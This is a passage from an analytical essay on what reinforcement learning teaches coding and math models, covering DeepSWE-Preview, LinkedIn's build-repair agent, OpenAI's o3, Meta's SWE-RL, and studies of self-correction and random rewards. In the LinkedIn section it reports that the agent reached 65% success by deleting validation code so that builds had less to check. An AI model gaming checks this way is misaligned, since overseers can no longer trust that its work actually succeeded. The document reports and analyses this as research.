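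The team calls these examples anecdotes. It gives no counts and doesn't show what Qwen3-32B did on the same tasks before training. The announcement says the agent "seems to always try" to find the relevant tests. Naman Jain, who worked on both DeepSWE and R2E-Gym, was later more cautious in a Berkeley thesis, *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026). Jain writes that the agent "sometimes" reasons through edge cases and searches for regression tests, and calls both this behaviour and the uneven thinking "useful as color".

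There is slightly more evidence about thinking time. In one training run, the average response became shorter while the number of steps rose, and Together AI concludes that thinking per step dropped sharply. Jain describes the same curve as the length per step. If Jain is right, some of the drop may come from a larger share of easy steps. Suppose an agent always spends 2,000 tokens on each of five hard steps and 150 on each easy one. With 15 easy steps, the average is about 610 tokens per step. With 35, it is about 380, although the agent spends as much on each kind of step as before. Showing that training taught the model to fit its thinking to the step would require thinking lengths for each kind of step, before and after training.

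### What the tasks and the prompt already asked for

The reward depends heavily on regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. A patch earns 1 only if it passes both the tests that the bug made fail and a selection of tests that passed all along. Xu and colleagues found that for most R2E-Gym tasks, regression tests greatly outnumber tests of the fix itself. So when the agent runs a project's existing tests, it checks much the same thing as the reward does. The agent isn't directly rewarded for running them, but this habit probably affects the pass rate.

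R2E-Gym's bug reports also make the bugs easy to reproduce. A language model wrote the reports from the code change and the failing tests, and was told to include short test code that shows the bug. One report, about an image library, contains a few lines of Python that open a picture and shrink it to a thumbnail, which an agent can paste into a file and run. Because the snippet derives from tests that also decide the reward, such a script will often resemble part of the hidden test. Checking its work probably predicts an agent's success better on these tasks than on bugs that users report in their own words, so training on these tasks would reinforce checking more strongly.

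The instructions for the agent that comes with *R2E-Gym* include writing reproduction scripts and testing the fix. The model card, Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, tells users to run the model with R2E-Gym's prompts. So the agent was very probably instructed to do both throughout training, and neither counts as a habit it developed on its own.

Edge cases are less clear, because R2E-Gym's task description doesn't mention them, though comparable prompts do. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another agent trained on software bugs a system prompt that asks for a script to reproduce the error and a second run after the fix. The prompt then adds, "Think about edge cases and make sure your fix handles them as well." An agent with that prompt could behave exactly as in DeepSWE's main example just by following instructions.

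The announcement and the model card don't include DeepSWE's prompt. The example in R2E-Gym's public code loads the agent's settings from edit_fn_calling.yaml, so that file is the natural place to look for the wording. If the prompt has a similar line about edge cases, training may still have made the agent follow it more often, which would be an improvement but not the kind that "emergent" suggests.

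### Why ignoring unfinished attempts favours testing

The DeepSWE team removed GRPO's division by length, so the smaller penalty for long failures described earlier can't explain why this agent's attempts grew longer, though another part of the training method might.

DeepSWE-Preview was trained with a rule called compact filtering, which excludes every attempt that reaches the limit on context, steps or time. The model is updated only on attempts that the agent chose to submit. Without this rule, an agent might find a correct patch by chance in ten steps, change unrelated files until it ran out of steps, and still earn the reward, so training would reinforce the unrelated changes too. Together AI says the rule also encourages rigorous testing, because the agent has to be confident enough to submit.

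A small example shows how this could work. Running tests takes time, so attempts with tests run out of steps more often. Suppose that four of eight attempts at a task run tests, and that two of these attempts pass and two run out of steps. The other four skip testing, and two pass and two fail. According to *SWE-Master* (2026), DeepSWE's rule gives unfinished attempts a reward of 0 and masks them, so their tokens don't affect the update. The mean reward across all eight attempts is therefore 0.5.

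| Attempts | Outcome | Sum of advantages, no masking | Sum of advantages, masking |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2 with tests | submitted, passed | +1 | +1 |
| 2 with tests | ran out of steps | −1 | 0 |
| 2 without tests | submitted, passed | +1 | +1 |
| 2 without tests | submitted, failed | −1 | −1 |

Without masking, both ways of working sum to zero, so there is no push toward either. With masking, the attempts with tests sum to +1 and those without still sum to zero. The update now favours testing, because the time that tests take no longer counts against them. (If the trainer also leaves unfinished attempts out of the mean, the sums become +0.67 and −0.67, which points the same way.)

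The same arithmetic favours any slow habit, including rereading files and repeating a command for no reason. An increase in testing during this run could therefore come partly from the masking, even though the reward was only 0 or 1.

Compact filtering also resembles Cursor's rule of discarding attempts with broken tool calls, which led Composer to make more of them. DeepSWE has some protection against this because a filtered attempt still counts as zero in the mean, which lowers the average that submitted attempts have to beat. As long as one submitted attempt passes, the update favours submitting over running out of time. In the table, the submitted attempts sum to +1.

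There is little direct evidence for the filter. When the team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, with and without it, the training reward eventually collapsed in the run without it. The team didn't count tests in either run. Jain therefore treats the filter as a lesson about stability and doesn't credit it with any particular share of the final score.

*SWE-Master* reports the opposite result. When DeepSWE's masking rule was applied to a model that had already imitated many long rollouts, the reward fell steadily until training collapsed. The paper attributes this to the different starting model and the harder data. With its own reward scheme, training was stable and the rollouts still grew longer, so they can lengthen without masking. Repeating the DeepSWE run with unfinished attempts counted as ordinary failures, then comparing the number of test runs, could show how much of the agent's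 testing depends on masking.

### The variants that failed

The team also tried supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It trained four versions of Qwen3-32B to imitate rollouts from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without thinking. According to Jain, all four stopped improving after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

The fine-tuned versions were already good before reinforcement learning, so this is less of a victory for reinforcement learning alone than it sounds. Together AI describes them as slightly weaker than SWE-agent-LM-32B, which scores 40.2% in its table. Imitation had therefore taken Qwen3-32B most of the way to the 42.2% that reinforcement learning reached. If the Claude rollouts regularly included testing, the fine-tuned versions would have tested in nearly every attempt from the start, leaving the update little to reinforce. This may be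 one reason they stalled, but the team published no measurements that would confirm it.

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning does not always fail. *SWE-TRACE* lists SWE-Master's 32B agent, which was trained in that order, at 61.4% in R2E-Gym's harness. That agent started from a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so the two scores don't show which recipe is better.

Training on tasks from SWE-smith or SWE-Gym instead of R2E-Gym gave only limited gains, because all the attempts at a task often failed and the model learns nothing from a group of failures. The model also improved little with thinking mode turned off. Jain concludes that the result depends on a capable reasoning model and on tasks it can sometimes solve, and doesn't show that the optimiser alone is enough. This fits the view that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviour the model already shows occasionally.

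### Counting tool calls at LinkedIn

The LinkedIn agent had the narrower job of repairing failed builds. A build turns source code into a working program and often runs checks along the way. The agent received the error and a suggested fix, and had to get the build to succeed. Its ten tools included one for upgrading a dependency (an outside library the project uses) and one called validate_and_build, which runs the whole build and returns the result.

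Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on successful rollouts and then applied GRPO for 1,000 steps in a simplified version of LinkedIn's system. Compared with the original Qwen3-32B, the success rate rose from 7% to 27% on the validation problems and from 17% to 24% on the test problems.

To see what had changed, they looked at which tool the agent used after each other tool. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times that tool $j$ directly follows tool $i$, the entries of their table are

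$$P_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}.$$

The original model used many tools, typically in the order a developer might. It found files, read them, wrote a change, ran the build and then asked for help. After training, 71% of its tool calls were builds, 14% were dependency upgrades, and the other eight tools made up the remaining 15%. Zhu and colleagues compare the original model to a novice who follows recipes and the trained one to an experienced engineer who goes to the root cause.

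In 100 calls with 71 builds, each of the other 29 calls can come directly before at most one build. At least 42 of the builds must therefore either open a rollout or directly follow another build, with no change to the code in between. Zhu and colleagues say the agent learned to rerun builds because LinkedIn's infrastructure was unstable, and take this as a sign that it knew builds could fail at random. But rerunning a build improves the chance of success with or without that knowledge. If a correct fix builds successfully 80% of the time, a second try raises the chance of success to 96%.

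The reward makes the habit even less surprising. Zhu and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 when a build succeeds, and the rollout ends there. Each build call is therefore both a check on the work and an attempt to collect the reward. DeepSWE-Preview gets no reward for passing its own tests unless the submitted patch also passes the hidden ones. The LinkedIn prompt also told the build-repair agent to verify its work with the build tool and never to give up.

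Both runs started from Qwen3-32B. At LinkedIn, before any further training, the model typically ran a build after making a change. This shows that it already checked its changes when prompted to, but we can't infer how often it ran tests in DeepSWE, which used a different harness and different tasks.

The comparison also covers only the original model and the one that had gone through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no matrix for the model after fine-tuning alone. Some of the fine-tuning rollouts came from GPT-4.1, and all of them had ended in a successful build. The agent could therefore have learned to build more often by imitation, before reinforcement learning began.

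The dependency upgrades partly reflect the choice of tasks. Zhu and colleagues classified 81% of the 2,469 training errors as dependency problems. Their method favoured this category, because it assigned any error that mentioned dependencies to it before trying the others, but the true share is probably still large. A model with a dedicated tool for the most common problem can gain a lot just by trying that tool first. This habit is useful at LinkedIn, where new failures probably have similar causes, but it is weaker evidence of a general skill in diagnosing builds. When Zhu and colleagues tested the trained agent in LinkedIn's full system, it did only marginally better than the original model.

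They then extended the training to 3,000 steps, and success rose to 65%, but the agent had achieved this by removing validation code so that the build had less to check. LinkedIn's full system uses a second language model to make sure that a fix doesn't reduce test coverage, but Zhu and colleagues had turned it off during reinforcement learning and relied on manual spot checks. They don't report when the agent first removed a check, so the gains at 1,000 steps may also have come partly from removed checks. Counting builds wouldn't have revealed the problem, because an agent that deletes checks still has to run the build to collect its reward.

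### A count for DeepSWE-Preview

A similar count for DeepSWE-Preview would be easier to interpret, because no fine-tuning stage comes between the starting model and the trained one. Both models' weights are public. rLLM provides a script for running the agent on SWE-bench Verified, and R2E-Gym's software saves each attempt's full transcript, final patch and reason for stopping. Someone could give both models the benchmark's 500 tasks, with and without the prompt's instructions to test, and count how often each model writes a reproduction script, runs existing tests after its last edit, or tries inputs that the bug report doesn't mention. This wouldn't require repeating the original training, which took about 9,200 processor-hours.

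The stopping reasons would be especially useful. If Qwen3-32B often runs out of steps before testing, it will seem to test less than the trained agent, even if it would have tested just as often given enough steps. Comparing only submitted attempts would reduce this problem, although the two models may submit on different tasks.

Such a comparison would show how much each habit changed but not when. Agentica's public page lists five models, none of which is an intermediate checkpoint of DeepSWE-Preview. The training logs could show when the habits changed if they include the text of the rollouts and not just reward curves.

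The announcement, the model card and Jain's thesis contain no such count, and nobody appears to have published one since. Other teams have made similar comparisons for their own agents. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) measures an agent's behaviour before and after reinforcement learning in every rollout on the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three rollouts per task for each version. The agent explored more after reinforcement learning, and a language model that read 30 pairs of rollouts preferred the later version's work in 25.

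*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) comes closer to DeepSWE's claim about regression tests. It compares rollouts from before and after training on several benchmarks, including an unrelated set of 113 tasks from Datacurve that is also called DeepSWE. The paper reports that the original model sometimes failed by meeting the new requirement but breaking something that had worked before, whereas the trained model kept track of what had to stay the same. Such breakage was uncommon, however, as 84% of the original model's 83 failed runs on Datacurve's tasks kept every regression test passing. The comparison also concentrated on tasks that only the trained model had solved, where its habits would naturally look good. The median number of steps on the 113 tasks fell from 150 to 98, so any greater care by the trained model did not come from longer rollouts.

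## OpenAI's o3 and Meta's SWE-RL: a checking strategy and a transfer of skill

In February 2025, several months before Composer and DeepSWE-Preview came out, OpenAI and Meta each reported an unrewarded skill more striking than running tests. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 checked its programs with a method similar to one engineers had built by hand for an earlier model. A model that Meta trained only to fix software bugs also got better at mathematics.

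### The procedure that people built

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares several models on programming contests, in which a contestant writes short programs that must pass hidden tests within limits on time and memory. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), OpenAI gave its reasoning model o1 further reinforcement learning on programming problems and called the result o1-ioi. The olympiad allows 50 submissions per problem. The model could write thousands of programs, so the engineers needed a way to choose among them:

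1. They split each problem into its subtasks, which the olympiad scores separately, and sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. They had the model write programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. They kept 256 inputs, each of which had passed at least 75% of the checks.
3. They ran every candidate on these inputs and grouped together the programs whose outputs all matched.
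4. They scored each program with a learned scoring function, and took into account errors on the generated inputs and failures on the public example tests. A group's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. They tuned the weights on problems from earlier olympiads.
5. They submitted the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down. After solving one subtask, they discarded programs for any larger subtask that contained it if the outputs disagreed.

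The grouping doesn't require knowing the right answers. Programs that solve the subtask give the same outputs and end up in the same group, so one submission effectively tests the whole group.

On CodeForces, a contest site with chess-style ratings, o1-ioi reached 1807 without this procedure and 2214 with it. Most of that gain came from a much simpler step: discarding programs that failed the public tests, which alone raised the rating to 2092. At the live olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions picked at random would have earned 156 on average.

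### A slow program to check the fast one

OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning and ran it without the grouping procedure. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that tried every possibility, an approach too slow for the contest but easy to get right. It then ran both programs on small inputs and compared the results. In OpenAI's printed example, o3 generates random strings of one to four letters, makes 30 comparisons, and finds no mismatch.

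An early version of o3 reached a CodeForces rating of 2724, on a scale where a contestant rated 510 points above another finishes ahead about 95% of the time. A later version scored 395.64 on the 2024 olympiad problems with 50 submissions per problem, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi had needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach 362.14. Leaked answers probably don't explain these results, because the contests took place after the training data ended and OpenAI also searched for copies of the problems.

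This is stronger evidence than DeepSWE's example of an agent trying edge cases. OpenAI's engineers had built a checking procedure around the earlier model, and the later model did part of that checking itself and still scored higher. According to OpenAI, the prompt contained the problem, its constraints and any sample tests, so nothing in it suggested writing a slow program. Providing a linter hinted that Cursor's model should use it, but providing a tool for running code doesn't suggest this particular comparison.

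OpenAI acknowledges that the overlap is only partial. o3's method can reveal a mistake in time to fix it, but it doesn't select which of a thousand finished programs to submit.

### Selection without the grouping

On CodeForces, OpenAI sampled 1,162 programs per problem from o3, ranked them with a learned scoring function, and submitted up to ten. A problem counted as solved if any submission passed.

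The appendix lists how many of the 1,162 programs were correct for each problem, so we can estimate how much the ranking helped. On each of 14 problems, ten programs picked at random would have had a 1% to 20% chance of including a correct one. Those chances add up to about one solved problem, whereas the ranked submissions solved eight. The rating of 2724 therefore reflects o3 together with a learned selector. The o1-ioi procedure had already used a learned scoring function.

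For the olympiad, OpenAI used a simpler rule and submitted the 50 programs, out of 1,024, on which the model had used the most computing. So o3 still relied on a selection rule that people chose, but the rule wasn't specific to coding.

The results also don't show how much the slow programs contributed. OpenAI calls o3's techniques "a more than adequate replacement" for the hand-built procedure, but it reports no run in which o3 couldn't execute code and no comparison of attempts with and without a slow program. A model with much more training may write more correct programs in the first place.

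*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, gives the released o3 a rating of only 2094 on CodeForces rounds from 2025. This doesn't refute OpenAI's figure of 2724, since the model version, contests and evaluation all differ, but it is a reason not to treat that figure as a fixed property of the model. Hand-built procedures were also still useful in 2025. NVIDIA's researchers wrote one that fed the judge's verdicts on failed submissions into a 14-billion-parameter model's next round of attempts. With it, the model scored 343.37 on the 2025 olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

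### What o3 may have learned earlier

OpenAI doesn't disclose o3's starting model, training data or reward, but it says it trained o1 to write and run code, which let o1 check whether a program compiled and passed the sample tests. The extra training for o1-ioi emphasised "runtime checks". If o3 built on either model, it could already test its own work when its training began, and the only new part was the comparison with a slow program.

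Human competitors have long used that comparison, which they call stress testing. Tutorials and contest forums explain it, and a model pretrained on public text and code was almost certainly trained on some of them. OpenAI says the strategy was "discovered by o3", but the model may have used it occasionally before reinforcement learning began. Contests would then have been ideal for reinforcing it, assuming the reward came from hidden tests. Those tests include awkward cases that a fast program can easily get wrong, and a slow but correct program to compare it with is usually short. Bugs in large codebases can rarely be checked so easily.

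On this account, reinforcement learning taught o3 when a known technique is worth the effort, which would still be a real and useful skill. But OpenAI says only that o3 uses the technique "often", without giving a count or showing how the frequency changed during training. Researchers have sampled starting models to look for self-correction in mathematics, and anyone with access to o3's earlier checkpoints could look for this technique in the same way.

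### Rewarding resemblance

At Meta, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on bug fixes from GitHub. The model saw a description of a bug and the full text of the relevant files, then wrote out its reasoning and an edit. It had no tools and couldn't run anything. The reward compared its edit with the patch that the project's developers had merged:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong,}\\ \text{sim}(\text{model's patch},\ \text{merged patch}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

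SequenceMatcher, a tool in Python's standard library, computes the similarity as $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the total number of characters in the two patches. If each patch has 200 characters and 150 of them match, the reward is 0.75.

This reward can be a very poor measure of whether a patch works. Suppose the model reproduces a 200-character patch except that it writes `<=` where the developers wrote `<`. It earns 0.998, even if that one character brings the bug back. A correct fix written differently may earn much less. Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation because it may discourage the model from exploring other solutions.

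The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified with help from another human-designed selection procedure. For each bug, the researchers sampled 500 patches, ran them against the top 30 tests the model had written to reproduce the bug, and submitted the highest-ranked patch. Wei and colleagues consider it remarkable that the model could write these tests without having practised doing so during reinforcement learning. But the harness prompts the model for tests in a separate step, so this shows that the model could write tests on request. The starting model may have been able to do that too.

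Meta's researchers also claim, more surprisingly, that the training improved general reasoning. They quote passages in which the model doubts its first idea, considers alternatives or divides a problem into parts, and support these with scores on five kinds of task outside the training domain. They also trained a second model from the same Llama model, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). All scores are percentages.

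| Task | Benchmark | Llama 3.3 | SFT | SWE-RL |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing functions | HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using libraries | BigCodeBench-Hard, from instructions | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| | BigCodeBench-Hard, completing code | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 |
| Reasoning about code | CRUXEval, predicting inputs | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| | CRUXEval, predicting outputs | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
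| Mathematics | MATH, strict scoring | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| | MATH, lenient scoring | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | MMLU | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Several of these gains are small. The model solved six more of the 164 problems in HumanEval+. On BigCodeBench-Hard, which has 148 problems, it solved one more in one version and no more in the other. Only the gains in mathematics and reasoning about code are large.

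#### Recovered format

Strict scoring in mathematics accepts only answers in the requested format, while lenient scoring also accepts other formats. The gain is 10.5 points under strict scoring and 2.8 under lenient, so about 73% of the apparent improvement is a change in how the model presents its answers.

The reward offers a likely reason. When Wei and colleagues gave the starting model the right files and took one answer per bug, only 12.2% of its answers had the correct format. At that rate, about two attempts in a group of 16 would be well-formed. Suppose those two earn 0.5 and 0.3 and the other 14 earn −1. The mean is −0.825 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Wei and colleagues used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, so the well-formed attempts have advantages of about 2.85 and 2.42, and the rest have −0.38. The gap in advantage between good and bad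 format is several times larger than the gap between the better and the worse patch. The first updates would mostly have taught the model to follow formatting instructions exactly, a skill that could easily carry over to a mathematics test.

Format also explains much of the gain in bug fixing. The share of well-formed answers rose from 12.2% to 95.6%, and the share of bugs solved rose from 5.4% to 34.8%. The starting model's well-formed answers fixed the bug 44% of the time, and the trained model's did so 36% of the time. The starting model was therefore far more able than its 5.4% score suggests, though it probably got the format right more often on easier bugs, so the drop from 44% to 36% doesn't mean that training made it worse at fixing them. The comparison with the SFT model is better evidence of improvement beyond format, since the SFT model had the correct format in 96.2% of answers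 but solved only 29.6% of the bugs.

Other researchers have since found similar effects. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics on multiple-choice questions from other fields, and scored their answers twice. The first scoring used extractors from public code, several of which look for the answer in a box. The second used a program that also recognises answers stated in the text. Under the second scoring, 82% of the reported gain disappeared for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Almost none disappeared for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, because the original model already put its answers in the box when asked. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that training on simple arithmetic problems raised strict accuracy on a harder mathematics test by 13 points and lenient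 accuracy by only 3.

Another reason to doubt the mathematics result is that a better prompt might have raised the score as much as the reinforcement learning did. Meta's model card for the starting model, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024), gives a MATH score of 77.0 under Meta's own prompt and scoring. That is higher than the 73.7 that Wei and colleagues measured after training, though the two evaluations aren't directly comparable.

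#### Longer reasoning

Scores on CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about code by asking what a short function returns or which input would produce a given output, rose by 11.1 and 13.6 points. There is no lenient score to compare here. Format may have contributed, but longer reasoning seems a more likely cause, because a model that traces the function line by line will make fewer mistakes than one that answers at once. SWE-RL's prompt invites the model to reason at any length, and Wei and colleagues say that the model learned to spend more time reflecting on its assumptions.

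The SFT model's result supports this explanation. That model learned from written-out reasoning and gained 13.2 points at predicting outputs, almost as much as the model trained with reinforcement learning. The two methods had little in common except practice in reasoning at length before answering. If that practice caused the gains, the transfer is genuine, but Llama transferred a general habit of working things out, which it may already have had and used too little. Prompting the starting model to reason at the same length would help to settle this.

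### Did supervised fine-tuning really lose ground?

Wei and colleagues report that the SFT model got worse on average outside its training domain, but this result depends on how they scored mathematics. The model's average over the five kinds of task falls from 63.2 to 61.8 with strict scoring but rises from 64.7 to 65.4 with lenient scoring. Its scores did fall for writing functions, using libraries and general knowledge, but most of its apparent loss in mathematics came from formatting. The model trained with reinforcement learning averages 68.6 under both kinds of scoring, so it remains ahead.

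The two models also learned from very different data. The model trained by reinforcement learning learned from about 819,000 of its own attempts, 512 in each of 1,600 steps. The SFT model learned from synthetic edits with reasoning written by the original Llama, mixed with Meta's existing data for coding and general conversation.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* how much such differences can matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one correct answer per question scored lower. When they fine-tuned on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, including wrong ones, the two methods generalised about equally well. The best mixture of attempts beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from the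 model that reinforcement learning had produced. The results therefore weaken the claim that fine-tuning can't generalise, but they don't show that it could have replaced reinforcement learning.

### Attempts to find the same transfer

The closest thing to a replication is the last training stage in *Nemotron-Cascade*, which also rewards bug fixes for resembling the merged patch without running them. There, another language model judges whether the two patches mean the same thing. This stage raised three models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 3.5 to 5.6 points but changed their scores on MMLU and two sets of competition mathematics problems by 0.7 points or less.

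These models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on instruction following, mathematics and programming. They had little left to learn about answer formats or long reasoning, so we would expect the lack of transfer if those two things explain most of Llama's gains. NVIDIA's researchers also tried a text-similarity reward like Meta's on an earlier 14-billion-parameter model. With the right files in the prompt, its solve rate rose from 41.7% to 42.6%, a far smaller gain than Llama's.

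By contrast, *daVinci-Env* (2026) found that training on software tasks raised scores on a 500-problem version of MATH from 58.0% to 66.2% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 60.4% to 72.6% for a 72-billion-parameter one. MMLU scores hardly changed. The paper attributes the gains to the planning that debugging requires, but it reports only one score per test, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to format.

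Transfer within programming has better support. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* reports that the trained model scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 67.4% for the original model, in a harness not used in training. The paper also links each change in behaviour to something the training tasks and reward favoured, such as keeping existing features intact. Such habits are useful in any codebase, so they can transfer without any improvement in general reasoning.

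Wei and colleagues' result also comes from a single starting model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model on the same mathematics data, and on many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse.

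## Results from mathematics: self-correction and random rewards

None of the developers in the cases above reports training a second agent on rewards unrelated to the quality of its work. Without such a run, it is hard to tell which of an agent's new habits depend on the reward and which would have appeared anyway. Researchers training models on mathematics problems have run this control and several others, because their experiments need much less computation. A program can check a final answer at once, and small models with public weights are strong enough to learn. One of the runs described below takes about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, or roughly 200 processor-hours, compared with about 9,200 for DeepSWE-Preview.

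Unlike a coding agent, a model solving a mathematics problem usually writes one long answer and gets no feedback from tools. Many of the mathematics experiments also begin with a base model, which has had no fine-tuning, while DeepSWE-Preview began with a model that Alibaba had already post-trained. But both fields often use the same update rule, GRPO, and researchers in both report habits that were not explicitly rewarded.

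### An "aha moment" before the training

The best-known of these habits is self-correction. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the reward depended only on the accuracy and format of the answers. During training, the answers became longer and more accurate. DeepSeek described an "aha moment" when the model began to reconsider what it had written, often with a phrase such as "wait". DeepSeek had prompted the model to reason before answering, but not to doubt itself.

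Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting model, already questions its own reasoning. Others had suspected this, but only from tests of different base models. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base breaks off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then writes a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows.

R1-Zero did reflect on its work more often than the base model, so the training may well have strengthened the habit. However, Liu and colleagues found that its answers with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate than those without. This is only weak evidence that reflection is useless, because a model may express more doubt on harder problems, just as an agent may run more tests when it is struggling. But the finding does mean that more frequent reflection can't by itself count as a gain in skill.

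Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models that almost never wrote it. Median accuracy gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were 42.9 points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. In one of these, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4% while "wait" appeared four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Similar openers such as "hmm" and "let me check" didn't replace it. In the remaining run, the base model had used the word once in 434,190 tokens and the trained model used it about once in 3,400, so reinforcement learning can occasionally turn a very rare expression into a regular one.

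By contrast, fine-tuning on other models' reasoning introduced the word "wait" in 13 of 14 models whose base versions lacked it. In Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from every stage, "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per thousand tokens during mid-training, when its developers added examples of reasoning to the data. Reinforcement learning on the finished base model then raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own version of GRPO, the rate didn't multiply, so the amplification also depended on how the reinforcement learning was done.

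They also tested whether the word still signalled a problem. They gave the model the start of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether it expressed doubt within two sentences. After Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the model was better at telling the two cases apart, but it was also more likely to express doubt in general. The increase is partly useful and partly false alarms. The same method would work on a coding agent. Researchers could insert a bug into a half-finished patch and see whether the agent runs more tests than it does on a correct one.

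### Giving a model the habit first

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied the starting model's habits by changing them. They used Countdown, a puzzle that requires search more than mathematical knowledge. The player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Researchers trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way for 250 steps. Both began with low scores. From about step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished with a score of about 60%, while Llama reached only about 30%. Before training, Qwen had already shown more of four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target.

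This could have been a coincidence, since the two models differ in many other ways. So Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on worked examples containing the habits, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now improved about as much as Qwen. As controls, they primed it with examples that had either no reasoning or placeholder text as long as the real reasoning. With either control, Llama scored only about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't explain the improvement.

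In another version, every example showed the right habits but reached a wrong answer. Llama did as well after priming with these examples as after priming with correct solutions. This makes it much more likely that the habits caused the improvement, since the examples couldn't have taught it correct answers.

When the priming examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards. This fits the update rule, which keeps a habit when it accompanies success. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write "wait", and their reinforcement learning then erased the habit completely.

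We can therefore learn more from priming a model than from counting its habits before and after training. A similar experiment with a coding agent would fine-tune copies of one starting model on rollouts with tests, on equally long rollouts without them, and on rollouts that include tests but end in a failed patch. All the copies would then receive identical reinforcement learning. The DeepSWE team's versions fine-tuned on Claude's rollouts are fairly close to this design, but they had no controls for length or for the habit itself, so their early plateau could have many causes.

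There are two reasons to treat the behavioural counts with caution. First, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the habits, and Kou and colleagues found that automated judges can report the opposite trend from human labellers. Second, Qwen's checking changed form late in training. At first it wrote remarks, for example that a product was too high, but later it tried one combination after another without comment. A search for self-critical words would have counted this as a decline in checking.

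### Rewarding answers at random

Gandhi and colleagues varied the starting model and kept the reward fixed. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025; not the Shao of *DeepSeekMath*) did the reverse. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. They changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1 rather than 0, and the labels and problems that rule required. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

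| Reward | Which answers earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| Correct | Those that match the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the commonest of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong | Those that match a common but incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Each answer with probability ½ | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with something inside the required answer box | 13.8 |

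Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it penalises some answers while rewarding others. When rewards are random, if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are right too, and the two effects cancel on average. The gain therefore can't be explained just by most of the rewarded answers happening to be right.

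The effect of the wrong-answer reward is easier to explain. Shao and colleagues suggest that a common wrong answer often comes from mostly sound reasoning, and that the model must still produce an answer the program can read to earn the reward.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved under the wrong-answer and format rewards, but Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse under rewards that carried no useful information. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only when the reward was based on correct answers. A researcher who tested a new training method only on Qwen could therefore attribute to the method gains that almost any training would have produced.

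#### A habit that grew without information

Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math-7B that random rewards might have made more common. The model wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run code, and then made up the output. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, gave a result accurate to more than a dozen decimal places, and correctly concluded that the distance was $3\sqrt{13}$.

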